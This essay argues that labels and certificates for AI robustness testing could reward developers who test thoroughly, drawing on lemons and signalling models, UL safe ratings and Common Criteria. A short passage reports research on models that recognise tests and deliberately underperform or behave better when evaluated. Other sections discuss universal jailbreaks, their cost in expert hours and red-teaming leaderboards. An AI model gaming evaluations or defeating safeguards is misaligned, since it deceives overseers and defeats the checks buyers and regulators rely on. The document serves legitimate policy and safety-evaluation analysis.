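# Labels and certificates for AI robustness testing: how they could reward developers who test thoroughly

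## What a testing label is meant to fix

A label or certificate for AI robustness testing is a public statement, usually from an independent body, that a developer has tested an AI system to a stated extent or that the system has passed stated tests. Robustness testing checks whether a system keeps behaving acceptably under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. Safes, electrical goods and cars have long carried similar marks. Marks for AI are recent, and Malta's government launched one of the earliest schemes in 2020.

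The case for testing labels is mainly economic. Testing takes a developer time and money, customers cannot see whether it was done, and a competitor who skips it can offer the same assurances. A credible label would let customers, insurers or the law treat the two developers differently.

### What the testing involves and what it costs

An ordinary benchmark puts each question to an AI model once and reports the share of correct answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how much this score can miss. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants with altered names, wording or layout. Each model answers every question six times. The five best of 18 models were right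 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from under 7 percentage points on single tries to 29 points on this stricter measure.

In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It had 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had 11 in 324. A developer who tested only those three would have seen few failures.

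Building the test took months of skilled work. The team wrote original questions in May and June 2026 and variants until late July. Four people solved each original with pen and paper. The team then threw out more than half of the families because people found the original too hard or an audit found ambiguities and errors. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after data collection ended.

A fixed set of questions also cannot adapt to the system under test, so developers use red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find failures. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth, and recording in writing what the attackers could access and what counted as success. This record matters because "red-teamed" can mean anything from an afternoon's work to a long campaign. According to the *International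 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools can all change the outcome significantly. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or money.

The computing cost of testing varies widely. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through a demanding benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Teams repeat such passes dozens of times while they tune an agent, and thirty passes at that price would cost $66,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, gives each model a single run and attributes this partly to costs of up to thousands of dollars per model. But some repetition is cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has forty construction-finance tasks, and running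 all of them five times would cost roughly $35 to $57 at the list prices of two frontier models. Those repeats exposed inconsistent performance in DeepSeek-V3.1, an older open-weight model, which completed 67% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 38% on all five. Expert labour and delay are harder to reduce. Skilled attackers are scarce, and while they work the developer must either postpone the release or ship a system whose weaknesses it does not yet know.

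### Why buyers may not pay for it

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the underlying problem with a model of the used-car trade in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Good and bad cars sell at the same price because buyers can't tell them apart. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

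Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can prevent all trade. Quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale would benefit both sides if both could see *x*. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.

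AI systems do sell, so the market has not collapsed in this way. The milder part of Akerlof's argument fits better. When buyers judge by the average quality on the market, the return on good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it. Suppose customers would together pay $1 million more for a system they knew to be thoroughly tested, and one developer in five tests thoroughly. If customers cannot tell which developers do, they will offer every developer about $200,000 extra. A developer who spends $400,000 on testing then receives the same extra $200,000 as one who spends nothing.

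Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brand names work because disappointed customers can stop buying, but this requires customers to find out that a product is poor. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "credence attributes", such as bias, which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin attributes", such as the extent of a system's testing, which they cannot detect without inside information. A brand's reputation for robustness may therefore build up slowly as failures come to light, but customers have much less evidence for judging how thoroughly it tests.

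### Who attests to what

Certification brings in a third party, a tester or auditor that is neither the developer nor the buyer, to obtain the inside information. It is a form of attestation, which is a signed statement that a developer met stated requirements or carried out stated tests. The third party makes this statement under a published scheme, usually with a mark that the developer may display. Cihon and colleagues illustrate the roles with an example in which a corporation develops an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it and a government agency certifies it, for the benefit of consumers. One body may both assess and certify.

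Somebody must also vouch for the certifier. Bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service do this through accreditation, which is formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent and independent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), which came out of two years of discussion among academics, auditors and companies, treats accreditation as a normal condition for legitimate certification. Surveillance means checking whether a certificate still holds after it is issued, which matters for AI models because they change often.

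*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence from in-house evaluation (first-party) through contracted evaluation (second-party) to independent evaluation (third-party). Many certifiers are hard to place on this spectrum because they are outside the developer's company, but under the common auditee-pays model, the developer chooses and pays them.

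### When a mark separates strong systems from weak ones

A mark can be uninformative even if the certifier is honest. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a signal such as education distinguishes good job applicants from poor ones only if good applicants can acquire it at lower cost. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2, and education does not change what either group produces. A level *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not get that much education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then use education to tell the two groups apart.

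A testing certificate can work in the same way. In a hypothetical scheme, each attempt costs the developer $400,000, and a robust system passes 80% of independent attempts while a fragile one passes 10%. A developer who keeps applying until it succeeds needs on average 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts with the robust system, at an expected cost of $500,000, and 1/0.1 = 10 attempts with the fragile one, at $4 million. If the certificate is worth between $500,000 and $4 million, only the robust system's developer gains by applying. If it is worth less, neither developer applies, and if it is worth more, both apply and, with unlimited attempts, both eventually get it.

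The width of the range depends on how reliably the test fails fragile systems.

| Robust system passes | Fragile system passes | Expected cost, robust | Expected cost, fragile | Certificate values that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $0.5 million | $4 million | $0.5 million to $4 million |
| 80% | 40% | $0.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million to $1 million |
| 80% | 80% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | none |
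| 100% | 100% | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | none |

The bottom row shows the lax certifier, who passes everyone. Both developers pay $400,000 and get the certificate, so a buyer learns only that somebody paid the fee. Real schemes have come close to this, including the well-known TRUSTe privacy seal for websites. In Spence's account, a signal lasts only while experience keeps confirming what employers believe about it, and the same holds for buyers of AI. Once they notice that certified systems fail as often as others, they stop paying extra for the certificate, and the robust developer has no reason to apply either.

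Raising the fee does not help. At $800,000 an attempt, the expected cost is $1 million for the robust developer and $8 million for the fragile one, still eight times as much, and a robust developer who values the certificate at $700,000 drops out. Publishing failures separates the two developers better. The robust system fails an average of 0.25 times before it passes, and the fragile one fails nine times. If each published failure costs a developer $200,000 in lost business, the expected cost rises by $50,000 for the robust developer and $1.8 million for the fragile one. Cihon and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the management literature, where researchers advise certifiers to avoid onerous assessments but make failure expensive.

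Limiting the number of attempts is another safeguard. Suppose half of all systems are robust, and the certificate is so valuable that every developer applies. If each system gets one attempt, 40% of all systems are robust and pass, while 5% are fragile and pass, so about 89% of certificate holders are robust. With unlimited attempts, that share falls to 50%, the same as among all systems.

The arithmetic holds only if attempts are independent and each has the same chance of passing. If the certifier reuses its questions, the developer of a fragile system can raise its pass rate by training it on those questions, without making it more robust. Repairing the underlying weakness between attempts also raises the pass rate, but it gives the buyer a better product.

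### Effort, results and procedures

The scheme in the example awards a result-based mark, which shows how the system performed in the tests. An effort-based mark shows how much testing took place or how deep it went, and it creates very different incentives. Suppose a developer buys $400,000 worth of red-teaming and receives a mark whatever the red team finds. Developers of robust and fragile systems pay the same amount, so Spence's condition fails and the mark cannot distinguish between their systems. If half of all systems were robust before the testing, and nobody acts on the findings, half of the marked systems are robust afterwards.

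An effort-based mark can still be valuable if developers repair the flaws that the red team reports. If they turn 60% of the fragile systems into robust ones, the robust share among marked systems rises from 50% to 80%, and a sensible buyer will pay for that improvement. In Spence's model, by contrast, the signal sorts people without improving them. A scheme could require developers to fix serious flaws before they receive the mark. This would cost the developer of a fragile system more and so restore some of the sorting, but the mark would then depend on results as well as effort.

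Hours are also a poor measure of effort unless adjusted. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure called Cumulative Red-Team Hours for setting safeguards on models that AI companies use internally. The formula is Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*, where *h* is an evaluator's hours, *ι* a weight for independence and *α* a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, and access through the ordinary outside interface has a weight of 0.2. If two testers are equally independent, 500 hours through the outside interface count the same as 100 hours with full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and would also discount hours spent on areas that other testers have already exhausted. Mehta concedes that a highly tested model is not always safer, but says an untested one is more uncertain. The proposal also includes a measure based on results, which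 scores from 0 to 1 how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and restrains its use of tools under attack.

Some schemes grade their evaluations in assurance levels, which show how much confidence an evaluation justifies. Buyers can then see how deeply a product was tested. Marks based on test results can mislead buyers of AI, although they look more useful, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it will in use. Mehta cites research on this ability, called evaluation awareness, and on models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test.

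A management-system certificate confirms that an organisation follows set procedures. It does not assess any one product, so a company could hold the certificate, run an orderly testing department and still sell a fragile system. The leading example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from two international standards bodies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten instruments for governing AI and rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, "partial" on measurement, and "none" on impact and on market signalling.

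Procedural certificates can still be useful. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies more often had the relevant practices in place and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These correlations may arise because better-run companies are more likely to seek certificates. That is a serious gap in the evidence if a regulator hopes certificates will change companies, but it matters less to a buyer, who mainly wants to know which companies are better run.

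### How the idea came to AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, was an early and influential statement of the idea for AI. Developers had by then published dozens of sets of ethical principles, but outsiders could not check whether anyone followed them. The report asked for "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. Third-party auditors could see confidential material and report on it, and they might audit, among other things, how much a developer tested for safety and security and by what methods. The report acknowledged that no established techniques for auditing AI existed and that someone would have to pay for audits, whether the audited companies, the larger firms in the industry or taxpayers. It recommended a task force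 to study the question. Brundage and colleagues also thought that knowing a laboratory has a red team could raise confidence in its safety claims, provided that effective methods exist and the laboratory can show that it uses them.

The follow-up paper *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) added that audits create trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Much the same conditions appear in the arithmetic above as a low pass rate for fragile systems and a real penalty for each failure.

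Cihon and colleagues described two ways a certificate can fail. It may misdescribe the system, for example when the system carries the mark without having met the criteria. Or the system may meet the criteria without this serving their purpose. A robustness certificate would fail in this second way if the tests did not predict behaviour in use. The paper reviewed seven programmes and proposals and judged self-certification easy to run but weak, because applicants have an interest in passing themselves. Malta's scheme had a dedicated regulator, accredited auditors and a fairly thorough review, but it had received no applications when the paper was written. Nothing in the paper suggests that the assessment was at fault. A certificate that customers do not ask for falls below the range in the worked example, and even the best developer then does better by not applying.

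Later work focused mainly on demand. In its report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute observed that standards writers, certifiers and applicants all have to invest before a scheme can function, and that none will do so without a sign that enough customers want the result. It called mainly on governments to provide that sign. *Market Development* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cited the Energy Star label for efficient appliances and the LEED rating for green buildings as widely used marks. It added that legislators could reward certified AI developers with some protection from liability.

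Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue, citing Akerlof, that a firm that pays for safety teams and red-teaming cannot charge a premium for them, because customers do not know about the work and investors cannot appraise it. Publishing the test results does not solve the problem and may leave the careful firm worse off, because competitors and plaintiffs can use an honest account of a system's weaknesses, while a rival that publishes little runs no such risk. Their clearest evidence is a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject and 14% rated their own risk assessment as good.

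The survey supports the claim that investors have trouble judging AI companies, but it does not measure prices or sales, so the missing premium remains a plausible inference from theory. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a certificate to cover more than a robustness test could show. They class red-team results only as "outputs" and think a certifier should look at how a system affects people once it is in use, including how it benefits them.

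One serious objection to labels is that buyers may not care about them, since many choose on price, convenience, speed or brand. One response is to build certification into procurement rules, investors' due diligence, insurance pricing and regulation, where people already have to judge risk. There is a precedent in SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law required the audit, but it spread because large corporate customers began to demand it from their suppliers.

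## Burglary-resistant safes: labels that state how long an attack was resisted

Insurers did for Underwriters Laboratories (UL) what large corporate customers did for SOC 2. Fire insurers pay when a building burns, so they wanted to know which wiring, doors and extinguishers were safe. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces UL to William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Merrill then opened a laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on March 24, 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. Insurers backed the work, and UL is named after them, since an underwriter is someone who takes on an insured risk.

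In 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* quotes Merrill's later description of the theatre's extinguishers. He said a man had put 10 cents' worth of baking soda into a 5-cent tin tube and sold it for $3. The theatre was in the position of Akerlof's used-car buyer, because a worthless extinguisher looks much like a good one until there is a fire.

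UL issued its first label in 1905, for a fire extinguisher. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, Merrill began regular inspections at the manufacturer's plant to check that later extinguishers were as good as the tested one, and soon extended them to all approved consumer products. The system still works in much the same way. A manufacturer submits samples, UL tests them against a published standard, and if they pass, UL licenses the manufacturer to put the mark on products of that design. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit a strong sample and sell weaker copies. UL can withdraw the licence if the products no longer match the design.

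Manufacturers pay for the tests and the visits, so this is an auditee-pays model. But insurers lose money if the mark is too easy to get, and they can stop relying on it.

### What a safe's rating means

UL 687 is UL's standard for burglary-resistant safes. In the rating TL-15, "TL" stands for tool and 15 is the number of minutes the safe withstood an attack. The test counts only net working time, which is the time that tools are in contact with the safe, according to Safe and Vault Store. The clock stops when the attackers rest or change tools, so a real burglary would take much longer than the rated time.

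Two testers attack the safe. A TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. The testers normally study the manufacturer's drawings first to learn where the lock and hardened plates are, so the test shows how the safe would fare against a well-informed burglar.

UL also limits the tools. For RSC Level II, a lower rating with a ten-minute test, the tools listed in American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* include hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and drills of up to half an inch. The higher classes allow more powerful equipment. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* points out that for TL-15, UL uses the same tools and usually the same group of engineers each time, which makes it easier to compare safes from different manufacturers.

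The table groups the main classes, which UL (2009) lists in full.

| Class | Net working time | What the attackers may use | Where they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Common hand tools and portable power tools | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | Tools and cutting torches | Door and front face |
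| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | 15 or 30 minutes | Tools | Door and body |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Tools and torches | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 minutes | Tools, torches and explosives | Door and body |

The suffix X6 means the rating covers all six sides. For a plain TL-15 safe, the standard instead requires a body equivalent to at least one inch of steel. The safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, since burglars who can carry a safe away can take as long as they need to open it.

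A TL-30 mark shows both how hard the testers tried (two people, half an hour, a known set of tools) and that they did not get in. The rating is a minimum, so a safe that would last 31 minutes gets the same mark as one that would last three hours. Because the rating is in minutes, an owner can compare it with the time that guards or police take to answer an alarm.

### How the rating earns money for the manufacturer

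Insurers may require a TL-rated safe for certain levels of cover, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. A jeweller whose insurer requires one has to buy a rated safe to get that cover, even if the jeweller can't judge how well a safe is built.

A rating can also lower the premium. Suppose a jeweller keeps $500,000 of stock in a safe, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of losing it all at 1% with an unrated safe and 0.4% with a TL-30 safe. The expected loss falls from $5,000 to $2,000 a year. If the insurer passes on the whole difference, the jeweller saves $3,000 a year, or $30,000 over ten years, and will gladly pay $12,000 more for the rated safe. If the stronger construction costs the manufacturer $7,000 per safe, the remaining $5,000 per safe would cover a $200,000 testing programme after 40 sales.

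These figures are invented, but they show why insurers matter. The jeweller cannot judge the safe and doesn't have to, because the insurer bases the price of the policy on the rating. An insurer with thousands of policies can also check the ratings against its own claims. If burglars kept opening TL-30 safes, it would stop giving the discount. Insurers have far less claims history for AI, although AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, already links repeated testing to insurance.

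### Expert hours as a rating for AI

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate systems that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is the closest AI equivalent to the attack resistance time on a safe's label.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time needed to defeat two leading systems released six months apart. The institute, a government body, had by then studied more than 30 advanced models. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time to defeat because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and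 required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Safe testers stop when the time is up, but the institute's experts carried on until they succeeded. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. A time rating could still work for AI systems, since every safe could also be broken into eventually. If the lowest rating were one hour, the later system would qualify but the earlier one would not.

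Any such rating would have to state what it covers. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking a model's safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UL solved the same problem for safes with its X6 suffix, because a safe with a strong door can still have a weak back wall. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

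The institute's results strengthen the case for a label. The institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). Customers can't assume that the most capable model is also the most robust. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and money companies put into building and testing their defences. If that is right, a rating in hours would reward the developers who made the effort. The evidence is thin, though, because the fortyfold figure compares only two systems.

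The published figures also cannot reward any developer, because the institute does not name the two systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, names four leading models and ranks them by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. A customer can act on "no break below $14,000", which has the same form as "no entry in 30 minutes" on a safe.

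More recent figures in hours are scarce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the UK institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The earlier seven-hour result was for a different subject, so the comparison does not show that safeguards had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure for the hours or dollars an attacker would now need.

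OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. The GPU hours show that OpenAI searched hard, but a customer cannot use them to work out how long the finished product would withstand an attack.

The hours also depend on what the testers can see. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguard systems, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so the testers could probe others separately. This resembles giving safe testers the drawings, and it should let them break the safeguards faster than an outsider could. Under Common Criteria, an older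 scheme for computer security, evaluators therefore score the attacker's expertise, knowledge and equipment as well as the time.

### Where the comparison with safes breaks down

A burglar who learns the weak point of a safe still has to drill through every safe of that design, whereas a jailbreak needs to be found only once. If the first attacker spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 others copy it, they spend an average of about 25 seconds each. A rating in expert hours therefore describes only the first attack. After that, protection depends on whether the attacker shares the method and how quickly the developer responds.

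Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A method that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score zero. The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale grades individual attacks, not models, but a label could still use it, for example by requiring a new rating when someone publishes an attack in the top two bands.

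Copying is less of a problem when the developer can repair the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a weakness for all customers at once, which no safe manufacturer can do for safes already sold. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Developers of open-weight models can't do this because they don't control the copies people have downloaded, so an hours rating for such a model would be worth little once someone published a way to break it.

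AI models change much faster than safes, which is a harder problem for a label. UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which UL reaffirmed in 2020, is still the current edition of UL 687. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. The company also keeps changing models after launch. Repeating the $200,000 test from the jeweller example every eight weeks would cost $1.3 million a year, whereas the safe manufacturer pays once and sells the same design for years. A scheme could require retesting only after major changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are major, and even a small update can open a gap in the safeguards.

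Attack tools for safes change slowly and UL can list them, whereas the tools for attacking AI systems include other AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once machines do most of the searching, an expert's hours no longer measure the work involved. FAR.AI's dollar estimates are a better measure here, since they can include computing as well as labour, but they go out of date as computing gets cheaper, so each rating needs a date.

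### UL's mark for AI products

UL now offers an AI certificate through its commercial company, UL Solutions. The certificate follows UL 3115, published on October 31, 2025, which sets requirements for AI-based products. At the launch, UL Solutions said its testing and assessments would focus on robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness and security, among other qualities. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples of what the certificate covers, from fault detection in machinery to customer service software built on language models. Products that pass may carry a UL Mark for AI Safety. The energy company Qcells and a firm called Omniconn received the first certificates.

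Unlike an attack test on a safe, the assessment does not involve UL's own staff trying to break the product. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (May 2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that it was delivering these services "entirely through document review". Customers submit documents showing how they built the system, and UL reviews their evidence on design, testing, risk management and quality management. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that UL 3115, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, leads to a verdict on a particular product.

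This can still reward testing, because a developer who has done little testing has little evidence to submit. But the reviewers depend on what the developer chose to test and record, so the documents will not show a weakness the developer never looked for. Slone also said that a certificate applies to a specific version and use at a particular time, and that surveillance and recertification are essential. Someone buying a safe can read "TL-30" on the door and know how long two skilled attackers failed to get in. The AI mark has no comparable number, so a customer who wants one must ask the developer for the test results.

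## Common Criteria and Singapore's device label: levels that grade the depth of testing

Common Criteria (now ISO/IEC 15408) is a standard for certifying the security of computer products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. North American and European governments created it in the 1990s by merging their national schemes. A certificate traditionally carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means that a laboratory examined the product more closely, not that the product has more security features. Singapore has used a simpler four-level scale for household devices since 2020.

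### How a product gets a certificate

The vendor starts by writing a security target, a document describing the product's security functions, the environment it will run in and the level the vendor is aiming for. The target may follow a protection profile, which sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, without prescribing how to meet them. Government buyers can write these profiles to describe what they need, but vendors did not originally have to follow one.

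The vendor then hires a laboratory. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how this worked in the United States. Vendors could choose any of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiate the price. The laboratory analysed the vendor's documents, tested the product against its security target and wrote a confidential report. A national certifier, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), checked the laboratory's work, published a summary and issued the certificate.

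In this model, the vendor pays for the audit and the government provides a further check. According to GAO, the federal committee that sets policy for national security systems has warned that a product's place on the certified list shows only that it met the vendor's own security claims, and does not by itself mean that the product is secure.

### What each level adds

The table draws on GAO's summary of the seven levels and on the guidance in *The Common Criteria* (2008) on when to use EAL2 to EAL4.

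| Level | What the evaluation adds | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification and a check of the user guidance | Threats that are not serious |
| EAL2 | A look at the product's internal structure | Older systems, or products without a full development record |
| EAL3 | Spot checks of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor searched for obvious vulnerabilities | Products that need a thorough investigation but no major redesign |
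| EAL4 | A review of the design and an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | Ordinary commercial products that need moderate to high assurance |
| EAL5 | A semi-formal design, and resistance to attackers of moderate strength | Products developed for high security from the start |
| EAL6 | A semi-formally verified design, and resistance to strong attackers | Specialised products in high-risk situations |
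| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | Extremely high-risk situations |

A semi-formal design uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, and a formal one uses mathematics, so engineers can prove statements about the design. Few commercial products go that far. In the United States, commercial laboratories handled evaluations up to EAL4, and the National Security Agency had to test anything above that level.

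When a vendor moves up the scale, much of the added evaluation is therefore a closer inspection of documents and development methods. A safe's rating also rises with the testers' effort, but the testers spend all the extra time trying to open the safe.

### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria has a measure of how hard a product is to break, called attack potential. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors it combines: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs to the product) and equipment.

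The evaluators' official handbook, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, assigns points to each factor. In version 3.1, an attack scores 0 for time if it takes up to a day and 19 if it takes more than six months. Scores for expertise run from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts from several fields, and scores for knowledge run from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets. Access scores up to 10 points and equipment up to 9.

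Suppose an evaluator finds that an expert could get past a firewall in three weeks. The expert would need ordinary tools, a few hours with the device and a technical manual that the vendor shares only under a nondisclosure agreement.

| Factor | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Between two weeks and a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 |
| Access | Easy | 1 |
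| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 14 |

The easiest workable attack on a product must score at least 10 for EAL1 to EAL3, 14 for EAL4, 20 for EAL5, and 25 for EAL6 and EAL7. The easiest attack on this firewall scores 14, so the firewall just passes at EAL4 and fails at EAL5. If somebody posts the manual online, the points for knowledge fall from 3 to 0 and the total falls to 11, so the unchanged firewall would fail at EAL4.

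The scores involve judgement. An evaluator who rates the attacker "proficient" rather than "expert" lowers the score by three points, which would also fail the firewall at EAL4. Japan's technology promotion agency, IPA, publishes a guide with concrete attack scenarios and a score for each, which should help evaluators score attacks similarly.

Finding a weakness does not always make the product itself more secure. According to Ruiz Gualda, if the attack scores above the threshold for the chosen level, the vendor can leave the weakness alone. If it scores below, the vendor can repair the product, or leave it unchanged and revise the stated operating environment, for example by requiring customers to keep the firewall in a locked room.

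The five factors would suit AI systems better than the point values would. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks would both score 0 for time, because each took less than a day. If a single expert used public knowledge, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, each attack would score 6 points, and both systems would fail at every level. A scale for AI would need to measure time in much finer steps to reward the developer of the stronger system.

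### What an evaluation costs and what it earns

GAO's charts of laboratory data for EAL2 to EAL4 go up to $350,000 and 25 months. Some other estimates were higher. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, quotes Schaffer, a defender of the scheme, who put EAL2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and EAL4 at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports a typical figure of $250,000 and two years.

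Laboratories and vendors disagreed about how long the process takes partly because they measured different periods. GAO found that laboratories counted from when the contract was signed to the end of testing, while vendors counted from their decision to apply until the certificate arrived. Vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin.

These delays made it hard to buy a current product with a certificate. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought certified products told GAO they had trouble acquiring them, and all ten complained that the certified versions were not the latest. This lag would be worse for AI. The quickest EAL2 evaluation in Schaffer's figures took four months, about twice the eight weeks between OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and its release of GPT-6 Astra.

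As a partial remedy, NIAP let vendors who planned ahead for updates ask it to validate only the changes in a new version. This is easier for a firewall than for an AI model, because engineers can often tell which of a firewall's functions an update affects.

Vendors accepted the cost because a large customer, the US government, required the certificate. From July 2002, federal policy required evaluated products for national security systems, which handle classified or intelligence information. NIAP's list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 by February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation.

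A vendor who makes $500 on each firewall would recover a $170,000 evaluation after 340 extra sales, and a single government department might buy that many. The certificate was also recognised abroad, since 22 countries had agreed to accept one another's evaluations up to EAL4. Ten agencies told GAO that they had also used the scheme to buy products for systems where no policy required it.

The growth strained NIAP, the certifier. It lost about ten of its reviewers in fiscal year 2005, while five to seven new products were entering evaluation each month, and a replacement took one to two years to train. An AI scheme that created demand would face the same problem, probably sooner, because AI companies compete for the same experts.

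### The objection that the certificate rewards paperwork

Critics say that a product can earn a high level with extensive documentation of a very modest claim. Their standard example is Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft had it evaluated against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which GAO describes as covering "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system". The profile assumes that users are well managed and not hostile.

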